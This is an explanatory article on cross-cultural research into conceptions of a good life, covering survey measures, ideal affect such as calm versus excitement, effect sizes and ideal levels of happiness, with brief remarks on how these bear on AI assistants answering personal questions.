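# Cross-Cultural Differences in Conceptions of a Good Life and Their Bearing on AI

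## How researchers study well-being and culture

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Psychologists, economists and national statistics offices have tried to measure it for several decades, mostly with questionnaires, and much of their work compares societies. People in different places disagree about which feelings are worth having, whether happiness belongs to one person or to a household, and what part God plays in a good life. These disagreements now matter for AI because people all over the world bring personal questions to assistants built on large language models.

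Suppose a woman of thirty-five asks an AI assistant whether to turn down a job abroad to live near her ageing parents, who are beginning to need help. The job pays more and would challenge her. Facts about salaries, flights and home care can only partly answer her question, because the answer also depends on what makes a life good. If a good life means developing her talents and being satisfied with the result, her parents' needs are a reason against taking the job, though perhaps one she could address by sending money home. If it means keeping her place in her family and doing right by them, she would need to justify taking the job. Telling her to do whatever makes her happy doesn't help much, since she may need to know how her parents are doing before she can say how happy she is.

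### What the questionnaires cover

Many official surveys follow a scheme from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. In its guidelines for statistics offices, the OECD (2025) divides subjective well-being, meaning how people experience and judge their own lives, into affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia.

Affect means feelings. Interviewers ask how much of the previous day a person felt, for example, happy or worried. They score pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately because someone can have plenty of both in one day. Asking only about yesterday guards against faulty memory, but it also means the answers don't measure how people judge their lives as a whole. A woman who spent the day nursing her sick father may score badly on every item and still not have wanted to spend it any other way. The answers also don't show which feelings she would like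 to have, known as her ideal affect, which psychologists measure separately.

Life evaluation measures ask people to judge their own lives. They usually ask about life satisfaction, which people rate overall from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected this rating in national household surveys. Psychologists often prefer the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", on a seven-point scale. The great merit of these measures is that respondents apply their own standards, but the answers don't show what those standards are. One person who answers 8 may be thinking of their career, and another of their grandchildren. The ratings also cover only the respondent's own life, not their family's.

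Eudaimonia, a word from Greek philosophy, is the sense of living well. Researchers study it by asking people about meaning, purpose, competence, autonomy and personal growth, which a record of yesterday's mood misses. Countries agree less on how to ask these questions, though, and a list that includes autonomy and self-acceptance but not duty or piety already favours one conception of a good life. The OECD sees a related danger in surveys of Indigenous and minority communities, where a questionnaire can give too much weight to individual achievement and too little to spirituality, cultural vitality or connection to land.

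Flourishing is the broadest of these measures, covering several domains such as health, meaning, character and relationships. Researchers must choose the domains and decide how much each one counts. A single total can hide the trade-off facing the woman with the job offer, who would gain achievement but lose closeness.

Researchers disagree about how the components of well-being fit together. The psychologist Ed Diener's 1995 theory defined subjective well-being as life satisfaction, frequent pleasant feelings and infrequent unpleasant ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* describes the work of Kuba Krys of the Polish Academy of Sciences and his colleagues, who treat happiness as one ingredient among several, alongside meaning, spirituality and harmony. They argue that the ideal mixture may vary between people and cultures.

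### The independent and the interdependent self

An influential explanation of why ideas of a good life might vary across cultures starts from how people see themselves. *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) distinguishes independent from interdependent selves. A person with an independent self sees herself mainly as separate from others, with abilities, preferences and traits that she carries from one situation to the next and is supposed to discover and express. A person with an interdependent self sees herself mainly through her relationships, and what she is like depends a good deal on whom she is with. In one illustration, parents are trying to get a child to finish supper. American parents bring up starving children in Ethiopia and tell the child to appreciate being luckier, while Japanese parents are more likely to mention the farmer who grew the rice and would feel bad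 if the child left it.

Markus and Kitayama draw the self as a large circle and other people as smaller circles that may overlap it. For the independent self, the traits that guide behaviour ("I am creative") are in the large circle, outside the overlaps. For the interdependent self, they are in the overlaps and describe how a person is with someone in particular, such as their mother or a co-worker. Interdependent people also have opinions and wishes, but they try to keep them in check for the sake of the relationship and regard that control as a mark of maturity. So a daughter who stays near her parents may be exercising self-control, where an adviser with an independent view of the self would see a failure to stand up for herself.

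The distinction between independent and interdependent views of the self is less precise than its fame suggests. Its originators described a general tendency and expected individuals within any culture to vary. They suspected that the independent view fits White middle-class American men better than it fits American women or people of other ethnic groups and classes, and they acknowledged that some views of the self fit neither type. The interdependent category covers Japan, other Asian cultures, Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe, which together contain most of humanity, but the examples are largely Japanese.

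Individualism and collectivism are the matching terms for whole societies. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede made them famous with a 1980 book that compared the work values of technology employees across countries. People in individualist societies prefer to act as individuals and look after their own interests, while people in collectivist societies belong to tight groups that protect them in return for loyalty. These terms don't cover every difference between countries such as Japan and the United States. They leave out holism, for example, which is psychologists' term for expecting life to be changeable and contradictory.

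Psychologists have had little chance to test such ideas widely, because most of their participants come from WEIRD societies: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Western industrialised countries have about 11% of the world's population, according to *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* (Hopwood, Son and colleagues, 2026). Yet 83% of the 462 studies in a recent meta-analysis of life satisfaction came from Western settings, while six studies came from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from sub-Saharan Africa. Findings from these studies may not hold elsewhere. The questionnaires are a subtler problem, because if Western researchers decide which statements describe a satisfying life, participants elsewhere can only agree or disagree with those statements. Even cross-cultural studies mostly compare a Western group with a non-Western one, so researchers know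 little about how, for instance, two African peoples differ.

### How large a difference is

With a big enough sample, almost any gap between two countries is statistically significant, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Effect size is more useful because it measures how large the gap is. The most common version, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within each group vary.

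Suppose life satisfaction averages 7 in one country and 6 in another, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. The effect size d, which is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, is then 0.5, conventionally called a medium effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, the two distributions overlap by 80%. About 31% of people in the less satisfied country rate their lives above the other country's average, and a randomly chosen person from the more satisfied country would score higher than one from the other country only about 64% of the time. A "small" d of 0.2 corresponds to an overlap of 92%, and a "large" d of 0.8 to 69%.

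In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) applied this arithmetic to the World Values Survey, which uses the same questions about beliefs and priorities in national samples around the world. They compared 86,272 people by country (60 in all), gender, age, education, income and religion on 22 variables such as trust and moral attitudes. The average overlap between two groups was above 90%. Yemenis trust science more than Americans do (d = 0.51), a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but the two countries' answers still overlap by 80%. India and Libya differed most on that question, with an overlap of only 42%, though the typical respondent in both countries was on the trusting side of the scale.

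Overlap between two groups can also make the difference between them look smaller than it is. People's answers to a single survey question are noisy, and the noise widens both distributions, so they overlap more. A gap can matter even when the overlap is large, because a modest shift in the average can greatly change how many people are at the extremes.

### Whether two groups use the scale alike

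Comparing well-being scores across countries assumes that a 7 in one country means the same as a 7 in another. A questionnaire has what researchers call measurement invariance when it works the same way in each group, so that the groups' scores can be compared. Response styles are a common reason that a questionnaire lacks it. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, others favor them, and others tend to agree with any statement.

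Two populations whose lives are going equally well can report different levels of satisfaction. If both have a true average of 7 out of 10, people in the first might report their true scores while people in the second pull their answers towards the middle, each reporting 2 plus 0.6 times the true score. The second population would then average 6.2, and a newspaper could rank it 0.8 points less satisfied even though its people's lives are no worse. An improvement worth a full point, such as recovery from an illness, would also seem to matter less there, because it would raise the reported score by only 0.6. If everyone in a third population instead took a point off out of modesty, its average would be a point too low, but recovery from illness would still raise the reported score by a full point.

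Statisticians test for these failures in steps. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure a single concept in every group. Metric invariance means that a given change in that concept changes the answers by the same amount in every group, so researchers can compare how strongly life satisfaction is associated with income or health. The modest population meets this condition, but the middle-seeking one does not. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which neither population meets, because it also requires that people at the same underlying level give the same answers on average in every group. The tests need several questions per concept, so researchers cannot run them on a single 0-to-10 rating. The tests can also miss a habit that shifts every answer by the same amount.

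Researchers disagree about how much invariance to require. Some argue that strict invariance is so rare across cultures that requiring it would stop the research. Hopwood and colleagues take a middle position. They look for a version of the scale that works in all their groups, and treat a failure as possible evidence about culture. The OECD accepts that people use scales differently but considers the data meaningful. To reduce the effect of these differences, it advises survey designers to label only the ends of a scale with words and use numbers in between, because phrases such as "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently.

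### People, countries and cultures

A pattern between country averages can disappear or reverse among people within a country. For example, suppose 20% of adults in a rich country live near their parents, and 80% do in a poor country. In the rich country, those who live near their parents rate their lives 7.5 on average, and the others 7.0. In the poor country, the ratings are 5.5 for those who live near their parents and 5.0 for the others. Living near one's parents goes with half a point more satisfaction in both countries. But the national averages are 7.1 and 5.4, so someone who knew only those averages and the share living near their parents would conclude that such people are less satisfied, when the gap between the countries is due to wealth. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy, and work on cultural values is especially prone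 to it. Hofstede found his dimensions by comparing countries, and Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues note in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different* that he did not find matching ones among individuals. A country's collectivism score is therefore poor evidence of what one of its citizens wants.

How well nationality predicts a person's values depends on how much of the variation in values lies between countries. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, calculated that share from World Values Survey and European Values Survey answers collected in 76 countries between 1981 and 2008. They used a measure from population genetics, which they explain in *Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016) with an example about two Ethiopian peoples. If two-thirds of the Amhara and two-thirds of the Oromo say children should be obedient, none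 of the variation lies between the groups. If everyone in one group and no one in the other says so, all of it does. They found that 7.4% of the variation in values lay between countries and the rest among people living in the same country. Differences between ethnic groups within a country accounted for 1.2% on average.

Still, 7.4% is not negligible. For a yes-or-no question asked in two countries of equal size, it is the share you would get if 64% said yes in one and 36% in the other, which is a noticeable gap. Small shares can also have large consequences. Desmet and colleagues found that civil conflict is more likely where values are more closely related to ethnicity, even though the relationship is weak everywhere.

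Estimates of how much values vary within countries depend on the method. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's values and found that 79 to 84% of the variation in those values was within countries. They used sample averages, which hide differences between individuals, so the share for individuals is probably higher. Hofstede reported that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in his survey answers. Taras and colleagues also found that occupation, sorted into seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in how readily people accept inequality of power, far more than country did.

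A country can contain several cultures, which a national average would blend together. Hopwood and colleagues surveyed 1,912 people in Namibia in three languages, Khoekhoe, Oshiwambo and English. The Oshiwambo speakers came from the rural north, where families trace descent through the mother. The English speakers lived in and around the capital, and four times as many of them earned more than 10,000 Namibian dollars a month. Differences between the three language groups are not necessarily cultural, though, because the groups also differ in income and schooling.

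Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, used three datasets, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated autonomy, relatedness and competence highly, and the pattern held when the researchers checked whether response styles could explain it. Conformity, which in Schwartz's scheme includes honouring one's parents and elders, was the only kind of value that seemed to be specific to a culture and shared by its members.

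## Whether people want to feel calm or excited

Nearly everyone wants to feel good, but people differ in which good feelings they want most. The woman with the job offer might hope for the excitement of a new city or the peace of having her parents nearby. Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai has studied such preferences for more than two decades. Her early results suggested that Americans lean towards excitement and East Asians towards calm. Later data support the finding about Americans much better than the one about East Asians.

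### Affect valuation theory

*Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006) distinguishes ideal affect, the feelings people would like to have, from actual affect, the feelings they do have. Its affect valuation theory has three premises. The first is that people don't generally feel the way they would like to. The second is that culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect, while temperament does the reverse. An anxious person may feel nervous wherever she grows up, but she learns from the people around her which feelings to hope for. The third is that people act, knowingly or not, to get the feelings they value, so ideal affect should influence what they buy and whom they like.

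To compare feelings, the theory uses a map from earlier research on emotion. One axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and the other runs from low to high arousal, meaning how energetic a feeling is. The map has eight regions. Excitement and enthusiasm are high-arousal positive states, while calm and peacefulness are low-arousal positive states. Nervousness is energetic and unpleasant, and dullness is low-energy and unpleasant. "Happy" is pleasant without being especially high or low in energy, and "surprised" is energetic without being clearly good or bad.

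Cultural differences in the feelings people want may come from how they deal with one another. Someone who wants to influence others, by changing their minds or arranging things to suit her own preferences, has to act, and excitement makes action easier. Someone who wants to adjust to others has to hold back and notice what they need, and calm helps because it suspends action and broadens attention. Tsai and her colleagues argued that American culture, which treats the self as independent, encourages influence, while East Asian cultures, which treat the self as interdependent, encourage adjustment. They therefore expected European Americans to value excitement more and East Asians to value calm more.

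Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) tested this explanation in one survey and three experiments. They concluded that people's goals of influencing others or adjusting to them account for differences in the feelings people want to have, both within American and Chinese settings and between them. If they are right, an American who tries to influence others should want different feelings from one who tries to adjust to them.

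### How the Affect Valuation Index works

The theory's main questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index, asks about each feeling twice. For example, people first rate how much they actually feel excited, on average or over a typical week, from 1 (never, or not at all) through 3 (half the time, or a moderate amount) to 5 (all the time, or an extreme amount). They then use the same scale to rate how much they would ideally like to feel excited.

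Researchers average a person's answers within each region of the map. In the largest study so far, the high-arousal positive scale consisted of "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated", and the low-arousal positive scale consisted of "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed". If a woman rates her ideal level of feeling excited at 4, enthusiastic at 5 and elated at 3, her ideal excitement score is 4. If she rates her actual level of each at 3, her actual score is 3, one point below her ideal.

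People also use rating scales differently, so researchers usually correct the answers before comparing groups. The correction, called ipsatising, subtracts each person's average from their answers and divides the results by their standard deviation. Suppose Ana rates how much she would ideally like to feel excited, calm and sad as 5, 3 and 1, while Ben answers 4, 3 and 2. Both average 3, but Ana's standard deviation is 2 and Ben's is 1, so both get corrected scores of 1 for excited, 0 for calm and −1 for sad. On this reading, Ben wants what Ana wants but avoids the ends of the scale.

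The correction could be wrong about Ben. If he distrusts strong feelings of any kind and really does want milder ones, it erases a real difference, perhaps a cultural one. The corrected scores also show only how much a person wants each feeling relative to the others. Each person's scores average zero across all the feelings, so a higher score for one means a lower score for another.

### What the first studies found

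In the first of the 2006 paper's two studies, European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than East Asian Americans did. The second compared European Americans, Chinese Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. European Americans again valued excitement more and calm less than the Hong Kong group. Chinese Americans valued excitement as much as European Americans did, but they valued calm more than either of the other groups. Tsai and her colleagues guessed that immigrant parents had passed on more traditional ideas than young people in Hong Kong were growing up with. The groups did not differ significantly in how much excitement and calm they actually felt.

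The gap between actual and ideal feelings also predicted symptoms of depression. Feeling less excited than they wanted mattered most for European Americans, feeling less calm than they wanted mattered most for Hong Kong Chinese, and both mattered for Chinese Americans. A clinician who looked only for a lack of enthusiasm might therefore miss what was troubling some patients, though a correlation can't show whether the shortfall causes the symptoms or results from them.

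### A much larger test

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the individual answers of 31,034 people from 124 datasets collected between 2002 and 2022. With these answers, the team could score everyone on the same items and make comparisons that the original researchers had not made. Including unpublished work, which made up 18 of the 88 reports, reduced the risk that the review covered only striking results.

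The cultural comparison included 20,798 people in three groups: 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians. The East Asian group included recent immigrants and international students who had spent less than ten years, and less than half their lives, in North America. Tsai's own team had collected half of these data.

Actual and ideal affect were related but distinct. The correlation between the excitement people felt and the excitement they wanted was 0.44, and for calm it was 0.28. Across the whole sample, the average rating on the five-point scale was 2.76 for the excitement people felt and 3.54 for the excitement they wanted. For calm, the averages were 3.06 and 3.95. This fits the pattern Tsai (2013) described across several cultures, in which most people want to feel more positive and less negative than they do.

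Cultures differed more in the feelings people wanted than in the feelings they had. The table gives the gaps between European Americans and East Asians as effect sizes (d). The scores are ipsatised, and the comparison of wanted feelings controls for actual feelings, and vice versa.

| Feelings | European Americans want them | European Americans have them |
|---|---|---|
| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | more (0.32) | no clear difference (0.08) |
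| Calm, peaceful, relaxed | more (0.15) | less (0.08) |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | less (0.22) | no clear difference (0.04) |
| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | less (0.51) | less (0.18) |

European Americans value excitement more than East Asians do on average, but the gap is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.32 means the two groups' scores overlap by about 87%, and a randomly chosen European American would value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time. The gap appeared in data from Tsai's team and from other teams, in student and community samples, and in published and unpublished studies. It did not shrink over the two decades. East Asian Americans fell between the other two groups.

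The largest gap between European Americans and East Asians was in their desire for dull, sleepy and sluggish feelings, not for excitement or calm. Hardly anyone wants to feel dull, sleepy or sluggish, but East Asians rated these feelings 1.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.42 for European Americans. East Asians were also less inclined to maximise pleasant feelings and minimise unpleasant ones.

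### How the calm result changed

In 2006, East Asians valued calm more than European Americans did, but in the combined data European Americans valued it slightly more. None of the analyses reproduced the earlier East Asian preference, though the size of the new gap varies between them. The *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* give a d of 0.30 for the uncorrected answers and 0.11, which is not statistically significant, for ipsatised scores that don't control for actual feelings. The two groups did not differ in Tsai's own studies, while European Americans valued calm more in other teams' studies.

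The results also vary with the word used. In the ipsatised averages, European Americans exceed East Asians by 0.13 on "calm" but by almost nothing on "peaceful" and "relaxed". The gap is 0.33 on "excited" but only 0.10 on "enthusiastic" and on "elated", so the finding about "high-arousal positive states" depends partly on the word "excited". Translation could explain some of this variation. "Excited" is a common word of approval in English, and its nearest equivalents in Chinese or Japanese may sound more agitated.

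Tsai and colleagues think European Americans have come to want calm more. Their desire for calm rose by 0.009 of a point per year of data collection, or less than 0.2 of a point over twenty years on a five-point scale. Neither of the other groups showed a significant trend. The statistical support is weak, because the test of whether the trend differed between groups just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053). Different people also answered in different years, so the data don't show whether individuals changed. The researchers suggest that terrorism, financial crises, political polarisation and social media have made Americans want more calm, or that more of them have taken up meditation. These guesses can't be tested with these data, though they are consistent with European Americans' reports of feeling less calm over the years.

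European Americans now value calm above excitement, as East Asians do. Their corrected scores are 0.98 for calm and 0.68 for excitement, against 0.92 and 0.53 for East Asians. People can also want both. In the uncorrected answers, those who wanted more excitement also tended to want more calm, with a correlation of 0.40, though a habit of giving high ratings probably accounts for part of that.

### Differences within East Asia, and by class, age and gender

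Some gaps between East Asian societies are bigger than the gap between East Asians and European Americans. South Koreans valued excitement most, at 0.64, followed by Taiwanese at 0.59, Chinese (including people from Hong Kong) at 0.53 and Japanese at 0.28. The gap between South Koreans and Japanese is large by convention (d = 0.85) and more than twice the East–West gap. South Koreans also had the lowest average for calm, but their answers varied so much that the difference wasn't significant. Tsai and colleagues had predicted the South Korean result, citing the American military presence and the country's many Christians. Earlier work had associated Christianity more than Buddhism with valuing excitement, but they did not test either explanation. Only about 600 South Koreans took part, and a different mix of students and other adults could have altered the ranking.

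In all three groups, older people wanted less excitement, by about 0.006 of a point per year of age. At that rate, two people fifty years apart would differ by roughly 0.3 of a point, about the same as the uncorrected gap between European Americans and East Asians. Nobody was followed over time, so the pattern could reflect ageing or the different times in which people grew up. Women wanted calm slightly more than men did in all three groups. European American men and women did not differ in how much they valued excitement, but East Asian women valued it more than East Asian men did, and East Asian American men valued it more than East Asian American women did.

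Social class provided a test of the explanation based on influence and adjustment. Wealthier people tend to be more individualistic and more confident of their influence over events, so they should want more excitement and less calm. People who ranked their own social class higher did want less calm, but they did not want more excitement. The researchers suspect this is because their sample varied too little in class. Poorer people may also want calm simply because they are tired and under strain.

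### How far the data reach

About 52% of participants were in the United States and another 25% in East Asia. The 208 participants in Africa were all in Ghana, and no dataset came from a South Asian country. Participants were also young, with an average age of 26, and most were university students. Research on South Asians is only beginning. *Understanding Cultural Influences on Ideal Emotions in South Asian and Americans*, a recent study in a student journal, notes that earlier comparisons mostly involved East Asians and Americans.

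Measurement is another weakness. Of the 16 scales, one for actual and one for ideal affect in each of the eight regions, only five reached scalar invariance, the standard for comparing averages. Tsai and colleagues attributed this to response styles and relied on ipsatising to correct for them. But the ipsatised scale for ideal excitement missed the less demanding metric standard by a wide margin, though the uncorrected scale had met it. The excitement gap is more believable because it is similar in both versions (0.38 uncorrected, 0.32 corrected), but its exact size is not very reliable.

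In an early account for the Association for Psychological Science, Tsai reported that personality traits explained more of how people felt than of how they wanted to feel, while cultural variables explained more of how they wanted to feel. The meta-analysis could not check this because too few researchers have tested it since.

### What people do about the feelings they want

If people pursue the feelings they value, the feelings they want to have (ideal affect) should predict choices that the feelings they do have (actual affect) do not. Tsai and colleagues review many studies in which this happens, but they did not pool the results, so there is no overall estimate of the effect's size. Many of the studies come from Tsai's own group. Ideal affect is associated with the consumer products people choose, whom they befriend and whom they would hire. People who value calm enjoy gentle amusement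 park rides and exercise more than exciting ones.

The emotions people want to feel also affect how they judge faces. In games based on the Trust Game, players decided how much money to entrust to someone else. East Asian players gave more to people with calm expressions than to people with excited or neutral ones. European Americans treated excited and calm faces alike, even though they said they valued calm more than excitement. What European Americans say they want may have changed faster than their reactions to other people. American children's storybooks and the official photographs of American leaders still often show excited smiles.

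Sims and Tsai compared reactions to physicians who emphasised either excitement or calm, and found that people responded more favourably to the physician who emphasised the feelings they themselves wanted. Related studies found that the feelings people want also predict which physician they choose. A physician who urges every patient to get out and feel energised may therefore lose the trust of those who would rather feel calm, and an AI assistant's tone might have the same effect. However, a patient can trust a physician more without getting better advice. And since the feelings people want vary so much within each group, a physician would learn more by asking patients than by guessing from their ancestry.

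### Calm, balance and harmony around the world

The studies so far mostly compare Americans with East Asians, so they can't show whether calm is a distinctively Eastern ideal. The Gallup World Poll provides a broader test because it surveys national samples in most of the world's countries. In 2020 Gallup added nine questions, developed with the Japanese foundation Wellbeing for Planet Earth, about aspects of well-being that Western surveys had neglected. *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony*, published in the 2022 World Happiness Report, analyses the answers.

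One question was whether people would "rather live an exciting life or a calm life". Worldwide, 74.3% chose a calm life, 17.4% chose an exciting one, and 8% said both. Calm was the more popular choice in nearly every country. The countries where it was most popular were mainly African, including Cameroon (94.5%), Congo Brazzaville (93.7%) and Tanzania (93.6%), though Hong Kong (91.3%) was also near the top. Fewer than half chose calm in Vietnam (37.5%), Georgia, Cambodia, Israel and Kyrgyzstan. Two of those five are in South-East Asia, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people in the East prefer calm and people in the West prefer excitement.

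A country's wealth predicts its preference better than its region does, but still only weakly. Across countries, GDP per person had a correlation of 0.37 with choosing an exciting life and −0.21 with choosing a calm one. The report interprets this as showing that people in richer countries are able to seek excitement, while in poorer countries calm means safety. People in some countries at the extremes also seem to want what they lack. In Vietnam, 94.7% of people had felt calm for much of the previous day, the highest figure of any country, but the preference for a calm life was the lowest. In Congo Brazzaville, only 55.4% had felt calm. Israel is an exception, with low figures for both feeling calm and preferring a calm life.

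These answers show that a preference for calm is not peculiar to East Asia, but they don't refute the excitement gap in Tsai's data. The Gallup question is about a kind of life, and a person who wants a secure, quiet life may still hope to feel enthusiastic. Respondents also had to choose between two things that many people want together. Gallup asked the question in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when calm may have been unusually attractive.

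Nor do East Asians report having more calm and balance in their lives. The report compares 23 WEIRD countries with six East Asian societies and the rest of the world:

| Share answering yes | WEIRD countries | East Asia | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The various aspects of my life are in balance | 81.0% | 71.2% | 69.0% |
| I feel at peace with my life | 90.1% | 80.5% | 79.8% |

Reported balance was highest in Finland and Malta (90.4%) and lowest in Zimbabwe (20.2%). East Asian societies ranged from 60.6% in South Korea to 85.3% in China. National wealth correlated strongly with balance (0.69), less with peace (0.48) and only slightly with having felt calm the day before (0.25). A tradition that prizes harmony may not make it easier to attain, though according to the report, East Asians might have had even less harmony without such a tradition.

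Another question was whether people should focus more on taking care of themselves or of others. Worldwide, 47.9% said themselves, 27.8% said others and 22.8% said both. Only 25.4% of East Asians said others, compared with 44.6% of people in WEIRD countries, contrary to the usual picture of East Asia as collectivist. The share choosing themselves was highest in the Philippines (89.0%) and lowest in Pakistan (13.3%). The question may not measure collectivism well, because in a society where everyone takes family duties for granted, taking care of yourself could mean not becoming a burden, and "others" could mean strangers.

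The report also compared these experiences with how people rated their own lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Balance and peace each had a correlation of 0.25 with the rating, slightly higher than household income (0.22). Among people in the same country with similar incomes, health, friendships and moods, those who felt at peace rated their lives 0.46 of a point higher, and those who felt in balance 0.37 higher. Having felt calm the day before made almost no difference. The gap for balance was larger in East Asia than in WEIRD countries (0.58 against 0.29), while the gap for peace was larger in WEIRD countries (0.73 against 0.28). People may call their lives balanced because they are already satisfied with them, so these figures can't show that becoming more balanced would raise anyone's rating.

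Gallup has since revised the questions. According to Baptist News Global, 80% of people across 142 countries said in 2022 that they always or often felt in harmony with others, and 59% felt that the various aspects of their lives were in balance.

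## How much happiness people want

People who agree about which feelings are good can still disagree about how much of them a life should contain. The woman with the job offer may want whichever choice will make her happiest, or she may think that a good life has room for worry and regret and that being fairly happy is enough. Economists have usually assumed that people want as much happiness as they can get, and many psychologists treat happiness as the goal that everything else in life serves.

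### Ideal levels of life satisfaction

Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, argue that aiming for the highest possible happiness is mainly found in WEIRD societies. They reanalysed two surveys, one that Ed Diener's team ran with 7,167 people in 41 countries and one of their own with 12,819 people in 49 countries. Both used the Satisfaction With Life Scale. After rating their own lives, participants rated how well each statement would describe "the ideal or perfect person". In the newer survey, answers ran from 1 to 9, where 3 meant a statement described the person a little, 5 moderately, 7 very well and 9 exactly. The researchers used ideal life satisfaction as their measure of ideal happiness, so they counted an average of 7 as "very happy".

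In the newer survey, 97% of people thought the ideal person would be at least a little happy, and more than 70% set the ideal above their own level. But only about 15% chose the maximum, and about a quarter did not want to be happier even though they were below the maximum. In Germany and Iceland, 86% and 84% of people thought the ideal person would be at least very happy, while in Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan at least 70% chose a lower level.

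The average ideal was 7.45 in north-western Europe and 6.51 elsewhere. Krys and colleagues report this gap as a very large effect size (d = 1.93), but they calculated it from country averages, which vary much less than individual answers do. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same gap would give a d of about 0.6.

People's ideal level of happiness was higher in countries that were more individualistic, better educated, more technologically advanced, richer and more democratic. Across the 66 countries in the two surveys, an index combining these traits had a correlation of 0.56 with ideal happiness. Countries with more satisfied people also tend to have higher ideals, and after the researchers allowed for this, the correlation was 0.51. Latin America is a partial exception, since its people are about as satisfied as north-western Europeans but have lower ideals. Some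 countries don't fit the pattern of the index at all. In the newer survey, Australia and Poland rank near the bottom for ideal happiness, close to Japan and Bhutan, while Iran, Saudi Arabia and Mexico all rank above the United States.

### The climate explanation

Krys and colleagues trace high ideals of happiness to climate. The Gulf Stream makes winters in north-western Europe up to 10°C warmer than is normal for the latitude. In the coldest month Paris averages about 3°C and Vladivostok about −18°C, though Paris is further north. Mild winters lengthened the growing season, and Europe was still cool enough to avoid many tropical diseases. Krys and colleagues argue that people who had to worry less about survival were freer to hope for a great deal of happiness.

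To test this, the researchers combined measures of cool, well-watered climate, historical safety from disease and security from natural disasters into an index, which correlated at 0.53 with ideal happiness. When they added WEIRDness to the model, the direct association between environment and ideal happiness almost disappeared. This is the expected result if favorable environments produced WEIRD societies, which then produced high ideals of happiness.

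Several other histories could also have produced this pattern. All the data on ideals are recent, so they can't be used to test the order of events that the model assumes. Neighbouring countries also share religions, trade and institutions, so Germany, Austria and the Netherlands are hardly three independent pieces of evidence. Protestantism or early industrialisation could replace the Gulf Stream in much the same argument. Krys and colleagues accept that religion and politics need testing, and the climate explanation is best treated as a conjecture about a pattern that has large exceptions.

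### Scale habits and the wording of the question

Some of the pattern may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Krys and colleagues reply that extreme answers are more common in less developed countries, which should raise those countries' averages, yet their ideals are lower. This reply covers people who favor the ends of a scale but not those who avoid them, a habit researchers have often found among East Asians. Adjusting for actual satisfaction helps, because people who avoid the top of the scale will do so when rating both their ideal and their actual satisfaction, but it may not remove all the bias.

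The wording is a bigger problem. Someone who describes a perfect person may be thinking of what people ought to be like rather than what they would choose for themselves. In Japan, where people highly value constant self-improvement, a perfect person might never be quite satisfied.

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people what they would choose for their own lives. People chose a level of happiness from 0 ("only sadness, no happiness ever") to 100 ("only happiness, no sadness ever") and answered similar questions about pleasure, freedom, self-esteem and health. In a first study of 2,392 people in nine places, fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness, though more than a third wanted perfect health. A second study covered 5,650 people in 27 countries. Across the five questions, people in societies shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism,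 Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism averaged 72, compared with 78 elsewhere. A country's collectivism did not predict its people's answers.

These results fit poorly with the claim that WEIRD societies want the most. Germany, near the top in the survey by Krys and colleagues, averaged 72 here, below China (79), Indonesia (82) and Mexico (84). Sweden averaged 74. The two questions may measure different things. A German could expect a perfect person to be very satisfied with life and still not want a life without sadness. The average also combines happiness with health and freedom, so it is an imprecise test of either claim.

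Hornsey and colleagues tried to rule out differences in how people use rating scales by including questions without a scale. People wrote down the IQ they would like and how long they would live if they could stay young. In both studies, the median lifespan people chose was 100 years in the Asian societies with those traditions and 150 elsewhere. The IQ gap was 8 points in the first study but only 3 in the second. South Koreans gave the lowest ratings of any country on the five questions, but they asked for the third-highest IQ, at 132. They also gave the lowest ratings on questions about an ideal society, where the researchers had found no reliable difference between the two groups of countries. Some of South Korea's apparent modesty about happiness is therefore probably reluctance to use the top of the scale.

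### Wanting the good without the bad

Some people may want less than total happiness because they believe it can't last. Psychologists use the term dialectical thinking for the part of holism in which people expect good and bad to turn into each other. The *Tao Te Ching*, a founding text of Taoism, describes misery lurking beneath happiness. Someone who thinks this way may see little point in trying to stay as happy as possible, and may find that a sad period makes sense as part of a good life.

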